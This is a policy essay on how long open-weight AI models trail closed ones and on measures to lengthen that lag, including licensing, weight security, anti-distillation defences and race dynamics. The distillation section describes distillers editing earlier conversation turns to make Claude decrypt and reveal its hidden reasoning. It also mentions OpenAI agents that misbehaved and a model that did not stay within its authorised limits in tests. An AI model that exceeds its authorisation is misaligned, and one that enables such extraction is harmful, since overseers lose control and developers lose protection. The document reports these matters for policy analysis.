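Chip controls can delay a foreign open model only by slowing its training. Other proposals target the decision to publish, the closed models that open developers learn from, or the use of foreign models. Under most of these other proposals, one capable developer who refuses to wait can end the delay for everyone.

### Containment or a limited delay

Toner was responding to a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep AI capabilities that could serve as weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments guard the material for nuclear bombs. Their policy has no planned end, whereas a limited delay would hold back open models only until defenders have a particular protection ready.

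Containment makes most sense when the defence may never be ready. If a model could help someone design a virus that no vaccine or treatment would stop, six more months of delay wouldn't make an open release safe. Toner points out that containment is difficult because the controls have to reach more people every year.

A limited delay suits dangers that defenders already know how to reduce, such as software flaws. It restricts fewer people than permanent containment, because only a few developers can match a closed model in the first months after its release. An early failure also does less harm. If an open model appears after four months instead of the planned six, defenders have still had four months to prepare, whereas defenders who counted on permanent containment may have done nothing.

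### The first developer willing to publish

A capability becomes openly available when the first capable developer releases it. Suppose three developers could publish equivalent models 4, 6 and 9 months after the closed model. If the first waits three months, it will publish in month 7, but the second will already have published in month 6, so the three-month wait lengthens the delay by only two months.

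In general, if developer i is able to publish in month r and waits d months, the first open model appears in month

min(r₁ + d₁, r₂ + d₂, r₃ + d₃)

| Who waits | First open model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 4 | None |
| The first developer, for three months | Month 6 | 2 months |
| The first developer, forever | Month 6 | 2 months |
| The third developer, for three months | Month 4 | None |
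| The first two, for three months each | Month 7 | 3 months |
| The first two, forever | Month 9 | 5 months |

The delay gets no longer if the first developer waits past month 6, or if the third waits at all. In late 2026 the earliest open models were usually Chinese, and Amazon's Ergo came out well behind them. A rule that delayed only American open releases would therefore have been like asking the third developer to wait.

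The three dates aren't completely independent. If the second developer learns from the first one's published methods, a wait by the first may slow both. The wait might also encourage the second developer to hurry, since it could then publish first.

Özcan and colleagues give an example of developers making different choices. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. By July 2025, DeepSeek's open model R1, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the ability to help with weapons, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but DeepSeek didn't have to show that R1 was safe.

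### Z.ai's two-week wait

The simplest proposal is for developers to hold back weights voluntarily while somebody tests the model, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

At the time, no other open model came close to GLM-5.3 at building exploits, so the world probably gained the full two weeks. The wait cost Z.ai little because it could sell access to the model in the meantime, but attackers could buy that access too. Z.ai also released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, which can build exploits too, apparently before the two weeks were over.

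An extra two weeks can be useful if a fix is already being installed. In the earlier hypothetical example of 1,000 vulnerable systems, an extra 14 days would protect about 233 more systems when installation was fastest, but only about 31 later on. Two weeks is shorter than the 19 days that Firefox's security fixes typically took to reach a release before Mozilla sped up its updates.

A voluntary wait also ends when the developer chooses. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai published the model's weights 11 days later.

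### Release according to risk

Özcan and colleagues propose using tests to decide how open each model should be. Most models would stay fully open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable for science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. Some models might never be safe enough to share with anyone outside the developer.

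Özcan and colleagues would ask whether a release is safe under current conditions. This test would delay only the models that need it, and it could tie the end of the delay to the state of society's defences. For example, a model that can help make a virus might become safe to release once every DNA supplier screens its orders.

Giving the weights to selected researchers is risky, as the leak of Meta's first Llama model showed. A licence that forbids misuse doesn't help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes anyway.

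The tests also need a fixed standard. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against existing models, which are a moving target. Suppose five developers in turn each release a model that is 15% more dangerous than the last. Each can fairly call its own step small, but together they double the danger:

1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0

### Licensing dangerous weights

A licensing law would require a developer to get the government's permission before publishing the weights of any model above some threshold. Unlike a voluntary test, it could stop a domestic developer who doesn't want to wait. It would also give officials a lot of power over publication, and a low threshold would delay harmless models.

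In October 2026, China proposed using its export law to require companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of models above certain thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The Commerce Ministry cited the risk that non-state groups would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure and government systems.

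It isn't clear which models the draft covers. According to The Straits Times, it covers models that were trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or public safety, and that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) reads the draft more broadly. In its reading, any one of 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters or world-leading ability could be enough, and "important data" is a separate test.

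The size threshold is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed it, while GLM-5.3, with 753 billion, wouldn't, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at building exploits. GLM-5.3 might still need a licence because of its ranking. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists a separate entry for AI that finds software flaws, which might cover GLM-5.3.

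The draft may not delay open releases at all, because the government plans automatic licences for exports of open-source AI. On 20 November Akin still described the scope as unsettled. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Beijing is using the registrations to collect data for its final decision. The registration requirement evidently hasn't stopped open releases, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after it took effect. But if China later made some of these licences hard to get, it would affect the developers who usually publish first.

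In the United States, a licensing law would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because courts are suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before publishing. Around 2000, two federal appeals courts treated the source code of encryption software as speech, although one later withdrew its opinion. Courts might protect weights less, because nobody can read billions of parameters the way programmers read source code to understand how a program works. Supporters of openness can answer that researchers publish weights so that others can study them.

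Vagle thinks a licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights count as speech. In older censorship cases, these protections included clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt access to a court. A short delay while the government tests a model would fit those requirements much better than an indefinite ban.

### Protecting closed weights from theft

A thief who steals a closed model's weights and publishes them becomes the first willing publisher. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this happens one month after the closed release, and that otherwise the first open model appears in month 4. The average lag is then

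0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 months

Perfect security would lengthen the delay by only 0.3 months on average, but it would rule out the case in which defenders lose three months without warning. It would also stop thieves who keep the weights for themselves, whose thefts don't affect the measured lag.

Better security costs the developer money and slows down its staff, since fewer people can work with the weights directly. But it takes nothing away from users of open models and doesn't require a rival's cooperation. It is therefore one of the easiest measures to justify, though it can only keep theft from shortening the lag.

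### Measures against distillation

An open-weight developer can catch up sooner by training on a closed model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

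Anthropic's figures in September were much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them for five of the seven companies that Anthropic accused:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
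| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so comparing them can be misleading. DeepSeek collected about half as many exchanges as Moonshot, but at more than three times the daily rate.

Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that in the largest campaign, Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to every request, then used the results to train its Qwen models. The reasoning is more useful for training than the answer alone because it shows how the model solved the problem.

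On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, five of which were also on Anthropic's list. China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

It is much less clear how much distillation shortens the lag. Anthropic, which sells competing models, says the Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but neither it nor the American agencies have measured the effect.

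Lambert responded to the February accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, where he wrote that he didn't consider distillation a crucial factor. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but he doubted that anyone could quantify distillation's effect in months. Training on another model's answers sometimes makes the model being trained worse. The best models also need reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those.

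If each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumed, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That is roughly nine times the amount he was discussing, so his argument about quantity is weaker now, though his point about reinforcement learning still holds.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, allegedly tried to extract the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. According to Infobae, it found Fable's defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, so blocking access to the best model didn't prevent a large improvement, though it may have delayed or reduced it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks, some of which rewarded the model for finding security flaws.

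Anthropic has since made Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the main change:

1. Claude's reasoning goes to the customer's software in encrypted form. The software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from where it stopped.
2. Distillers found that they could edit the earlier part of the conversation and get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.
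3. Anthropic's servers now check that the earlier conversation is unchanged. If it isn't, they return an error or, if the customer prefers, remove the reasoning.

The check applies to every customer who connects their own software to Claude's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation from new accounts. Anthropic also stops one account from using reasoning that an unrelated account collected.

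Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new measures cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99%. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that this estimate comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the measures will work. The cut won't necessarily lengthen the lag much, since a developer may already have enough data or be able to get it from another company's model.

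Legitimate customers bear some of the burden. Some developers had to rewrite software that shortens long conversations, and Anthropic now charges for certain requests that it blocks. Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but a customer who sends ten million requests could still have thousands of them blocked.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about three weeks after Anthropic announced these results, with an open-weight lag of only 64 days. This short lag is weak evidence about whether the new measures work, because Moonshot could have gathered its training data before they took effect. Models whose training starts in 2027 will be a better test.

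### Selective bans on foreign models

The American government could also forbid the use of particular Chinese models. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported in *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* that the White House preferred this to banning all of them. Another option was to put developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies generally need a licence to supply. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer for distillation.

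A ban on use wouldn't lengthen the lag directly, and it would do little to stop misuse, as Amodei argued. It might even reduce monitoring, if American hosting companies had to drop a model and some of their customers began running it privately.

Banning Chinese models in the United States could lengthen the lag indirectly, by cutting the revenue Chinese developers earn from American customers and so slowing their next models. But those customers would pay more for AI, and defenders would lose models like the one Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. Bans make more sense as a response to concerns about spying or hidden faults, which are separate problems from the lag.

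### An agreement between the United States and China

Because the earliest release determines the length of the delay, an agreement is attractive: it could cover most of the developers able to publish near the frontier. If all three developers in the example waited three more months, the delay would grow by the full three months. A single developer elsewhere could still undercut the agreement. Mistral in France, which is committed to open weights, could do so if its models were close enough to the frontier.

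Chan proposes more modest cooperation. Besides common safety guidelines, the two governments could share information on groups that try to misuse AI and set up an emergency channel, so that neither mistakes a criminal's attack for one by the other government. None of this would delay an open release, but it could help the governments trust each other enough to agree on a delay.

Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because computers and biological laboratories lack large, distinctive sites that inspectors can watch. This is a serious problem for an agreement about training models or using them in secret, but less so for a delay on publication, because everyone can see when a company publishes weights. A government could still arrange a leak, but a company that wants credit and customers for its model has to release it publicly.

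It is unclear whether China would agree to a delay. In the same exchange, Qi Haotian supports cooperation on specific dangers, such as limits on what models say about chemical and biological weapons, but opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion" because he worries that they would hold back poorer countries. An agreement to delay only models that fail a test for biological danger would therefore be more realistic than one to delay all frontier models.

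### Making open models less dangerous

Developers can also limit what an open model can do without changing its release date. They can remove dangerous material, such as detailed virology papers, from the training data, or train the model so that its safeguards survive tampering.

Filtering training data has produced the more encouraging results. In 2025 experiments, small models trained without texts useful for biological weapons still lacked this knowledge after thousands of steps of further training on such texts. Safeguards added after training usually fail much sooner. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

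Tamper-resistant training is less mature, as is "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Özcan and colleagues question whether unlearning works on large models or survives determined retraining. Critics also say these methods weaken useful abilities. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still treated both data filtering and tamper resistance as open technical problems.

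Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on how to enhance a virus without making the model much worse at ordinary work, but the skills needed to exploit software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it. Z.ai wanted GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended.

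If filtering training data worked for biology, the lag in dangerous biological ability could become much longer even if the lag in general ability stayed at four months. But a single capable open model trained on unfiltered data would end the extra delay.

### The case for leaving open weights alone

The largest organised opposition to restrictions is an open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others, dated 24 July 2026. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* reports 25 original signatories, including IBM, Dell and Palantir. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

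The signatories compare open weights to the open-source software movement of the 1980s, which they credit with securing America's lead in technology. They say open models let startups compete with large companies and let researchers around the world find weaknesses and build safeguards, so that security doesn't depend on one company. Many signatories have a stake in the outcome. The Decoder points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and that many backers want to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also relays a report that OpenAI, which had signed the letter, was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

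The letter's warning about driving innovation overseas is a strong argument against rules that bind only Americans. Such rules would hardly delay the first open model, and they would leave people who need open weights more dependent on Chinese developers. The warning is a weaker argument against an international agreement or a short test that applies to everyone.

A longer delay also gives a few companies, and the governments that regulate them, more power over who can use the best AI. They could favour their own customers, charge high prices or cut off a whole country, as the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 briefly did. A delay of a few months for one dangerous capability concentrates power much less than a permanent restriction on all frontier models. But temporary restrictions often last longer than planned, so a law should set an end date for the delay and specify who has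 to justify extending it. The regular open releases that the Manhattan Institute proposes would also limit how long American developers keep such capabilities to themselves.

A longer delay would also hurt researchers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark. The tests show that GLM-5.2's safeguards do little, but also that closed models can hinder research into their risks. Giving approved researchers access would solve part of this problem, as long as the developer can't turn away its critics.

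A longer delay would also hurt some defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can help stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. But a company like Hugging Face, with skilled staff and its own servers, can use a new open model almost as quickly as an attacker.

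## Keeping closed models ahead, and the cost of racing

The lag also grows if closed developers speed up while open-weight developers keep the same pace. Some people therefore want careful developers to stay well ahead. Defenders would then have better tools than attackers, and the leader could use part of its lead to make its models safer. But a leader that speeds up also reaches dangerous capabilities sooner.

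### The lead strategy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this strategy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the United States and China to race towards superintelligence. He argued that a country with a lead of a year or two could use some of that time on safety, but one with a lead of only a month or two could hardly slow down at all. He also wanted American labs to guard their research and weights much more closely, since theft could wipe out the lead.

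In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, from early 2025, Amodei described why a lead doesn't last by itself. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by about three quarters each year, while companies kept spending more to train better models. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $50 million six months later.

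Critics think Amodei's strategy amounts to racing. The blogger Zvi wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's January 2026 essay in effect affirmed his commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead anyway. Amodei rejects this description in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says his "Race to the Top" means adopting good practices that competitors then copy to attract staff and customers, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he thinks this works better for the leading company, and admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

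### Spending a lead

If a leader is L months ahead and slows down by x months, its remaining lead is

L − x

as long as the follower keeps its pace. A leader six months ahead can therefore slow down by at most six months before the follower catches up. If it spends two months on extra safety work for each of three successive models, it will have used up the whole lead, unless it gains ground in between.

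The lead over the nearest closed rival is usually shorter than the lead over open models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November would use up 12 to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers, and almost half of a three-month lead over another American company.

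Holding back a finished model can also leave defenders less time to prepare, but not if they can use it in the meantime. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". For the last part of that period, Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview to find flaws. Anthropic lost sales and perhaps part of its lead by waiting, but those partners could still prepare.

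### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this problem. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

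Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to slightly below s − Δ. It compares two options:

- Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s.
- Overtaking is worth almost s − Δ, the chance that its own less careful project succeeds.

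The second team has no reason to overtake if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. The chance of disaster is as follows:

| Leader's margin Δ | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The leader takes fewer precautions as the second team gets closer, and none when they are level, because even a small precaution would then let the rival win by being slightly less careful. More teams make a close race more likely. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

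Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities. Teams that can't tell whether they are ahead have less reason to take risks. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

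These percentages aren't forecasts, because the units of capability and safety are arbitrary. The model also leaves out everything that happens after the first AI, including open-weight followers. The model is useful mainly for showing that the leader's caution depends on how close its nearest rival is. Even if open models are a year behind closed ones, the leader has little room for caution when another closed developer is equally advanced.

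In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch's index. With the leaders this close, the race model would predict very little caution, but both companies had paused some of their work that year. They may have feared lawsuits, regulation or the loss of worried employees, which the model leaves out. They may also consider a rival's success much better than a disaster, which would make e low. A low e allows more caution for any given margin, though still none when the teams are exactly level.

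### How a longer lag can bring danger sooner

Here is an example with invented numbers. Without racing, a closed developer reaches a dangerous capability in month 24, and an open model follows four months later. With racing, the closed developer gets there in month 18 and the lag grows to six months:

| | Closed model | Lag | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without racing | Month 24 | 4 months | Month 28 |
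| With racing | Month 18 | 6 months | Month 24 |

Racing makes the lag 50% longer, but anyone can download the capability four months earlier. The lag would have to grow to ten months for the open model to still arrive in month 28. In general, if racing brings the closed model forward by r months and lengthens the lag by g months, the open model arrives r − g months sooner.

Some defences still benefit from this. Suppose defenders need five months with the closed model to find and fix the most important flaws, a mask stockpile takes 26 months from today, and a new method for controlling the most capable models takes 20 months:

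| Defence | Needed before | Without racing | With racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws with the closed model | The open model | One month late | One month early |
| Mask stockpile | The open model | Two months early | Two months late |
| Method for controlling the closed model | The closed model | Four months early | Two months late |

Defences that need the frontier model gain, because defenders have it for six months instead of four. Those that take a fixed amount of time from today lose, and these include most laws, public health measures and basic security work at hospitals. Research on controlling AI loses the most, because it has to be ready for the closed model, so a longer lag doesn't help it.

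Conversely, the lag shrinks when the leading developers slow down. If open developers keep their pace, a six-week delay by every closed developer would shorten a four-month lag by about a third. People might then say that open models were catching up, even though those models would appear no earlier than before. A shrinking lag is therefore bad news if open developers have sped up, but it can be harmless if closed developers have become more careful.

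The example also assumes that the field speeds up only if the careful developer races. If a less careful rival would reach the capability in month 19 anyway, holding back delays it by at most one month and lets the rival take the lead. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic made this argument in June, saying that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation that the situation requires.

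But the rival's speed may depend on the leader's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic's racing gets others to race too. Open developers can also learn from a faster leader's published methods and train on its outputs. In the example, if they kept the lag at four months, the open model would arrive in month 22, and every defence with a fixed schedule would lose six months.

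### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more capable. The company used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

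This is essentially the lead strategy as company policy. A company with a large lead can pause and still be ahead, but one with a close rival might only give up its lead by pausing. Under this policy, though, whether Anthropic pauses can depend on a competitor's progress, however dangerous Anthropic's own model is. That competitor will usually be another closed developer, since the best open models are further behind.

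In June, according to Quartz, Anthropic said a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. An open-weight developer near the frontier would presumably have to join too. Such a slowdown wouldn't reduce anyone's lead, but it is much harder to arrange than a pause by one company.

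### The pauses and the calls for pacing

AI company employees asked for help with this in July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Nolan (2026) covered in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to Clark, the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories, who included chief scientists and co-founders, worked for Western companies, but Chinese developers could take part in the international effort. The request doesn't commit any company to slow down in the meantime.

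OpenAI did slow down, mostly because its own agents had misbehaved. After the Hugging Face attack, it imposed a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It announced a wider pause in September after another incident. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. By mid-November, though, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

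On 12 September, Amodei called for a broader slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

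He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that coordination between companies would need an exemption from American competition law. It also notes that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and that every step that would slow development depended on others.

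In his plan, Chinese followers are both possible partners and a reason to keep a lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he does not want any slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore supports chip controls and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so these measures would slow them.

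Chinese officials objected to being the ones slowed down. China's commerce ministry criticised the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state newspaper China Daily compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its rules before announcing its guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But the newspaper supported cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone. Chinese standards officials have also warned that AI might go beyond human control.

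The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### What changed in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic itself would slow down somewhat. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* gives the main measures:

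- Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models.
- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable successors. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

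The 14-day wait would probably slow Anthropic only slightly. Reuters also reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If we round that to twice as fast and assume the wait removed all of this help, Anthropic would lose about a week of progress per model. In practice it would lose less, because its researchers can still use the previous model. By the same estimate, it would lose at most 45 days of progress from a 90-day wait.

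Outsiders can't easily check the training delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company itself decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches therefore believes the schedule did change, but points out that Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

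Competitors also kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same period. None of this shows how Anthropic's delay will affect the lag, because the delayed model wouldn't have come out until 2027.

Amodei's proposed law would bind every frontier company, so none would have to give up its position to a competitor. A regulator could block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but the law would not limit computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Smaller companies would be exempt, so an open-weight developer could keep catching up until it reached the frontier, and a foreign one might not be bound even then. Amodei relies on export controls, including limits on renting data centres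 abroad, to slow Chinese developers.

Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI suggested measuring the pace by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published figures in late November on how its models' perplexity had improved, and asked other developers to publish theirs. Shared figures could help companies check that everyone is keeping to an agreement. Without an agreement, they could give a company that sees a rival close behind more reason to cut corners, which is the effect that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

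### Theft, sabotage and concentrated power

A faster leader is also a more valuable target, because a thief who steals its weights gets a more dangerous model than a slower leader would have had. The same is partly true of distillation, since followers can learn more from a better model. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic is using its delay partly to build computing systems that protect weights better, which addresses some of this risk. But the 18,000 issues suggest that its earlier models had weaker protection than they should have.

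Rival governments might also try to sabotage a leader they fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that a country that races ahead could lose control of its AI or gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. Either outcome would threaten other countries, so they might hack the project or even attack its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could deter such a bid for dominance. If they are right, a very large lead may be less safe than a moderate one, because rivals would have more reason to attack before the leader became dominant.

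Even a lead that nobody attacks gives a few companies a great deal of power. The AI Daily Brief discussed the debate over access to AI that preceded the employees' letter, and found that every viewpoint it covered depended on some person or body deciding who gets access. It also found that nobody had explained who would decide or why they would be safer or smarter. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video startup, complains that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also expects rules for frontier companies to favour those that can afford many lawyers.

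Critics also question how much a lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities it has to lead on, by how much and for how long, and why a better model would outweigh factories, energy and alliances. These are reasonable questions, because the lead defenders need to fix software can be much smaller than the lead a country needs for military dominance.

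### How much lead there is to spend

Supporters answer that if a careful developer doesn't lead, a careless one will. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks even Amodei's proposed slowdown gives away too much, while others think it doesn't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

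How much a leader can safely slow down depends partly on facts that nobody outside China knows. In June, David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that Chinese developers had very good models they hadn't released. Zvi agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and would go further. If they are right, the United States could safely delay for a few months, but each American company would still worry about the others, which is a good argument for a rule that covers all of them.

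A careful company may not need to be first, either. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. A company slightly behind the leader could still publish safety methods, attract worried researchers and give defenders strong tools without pushing the frontier forward. Nobody has measured how much influence over its competitors it would lose by not leading.
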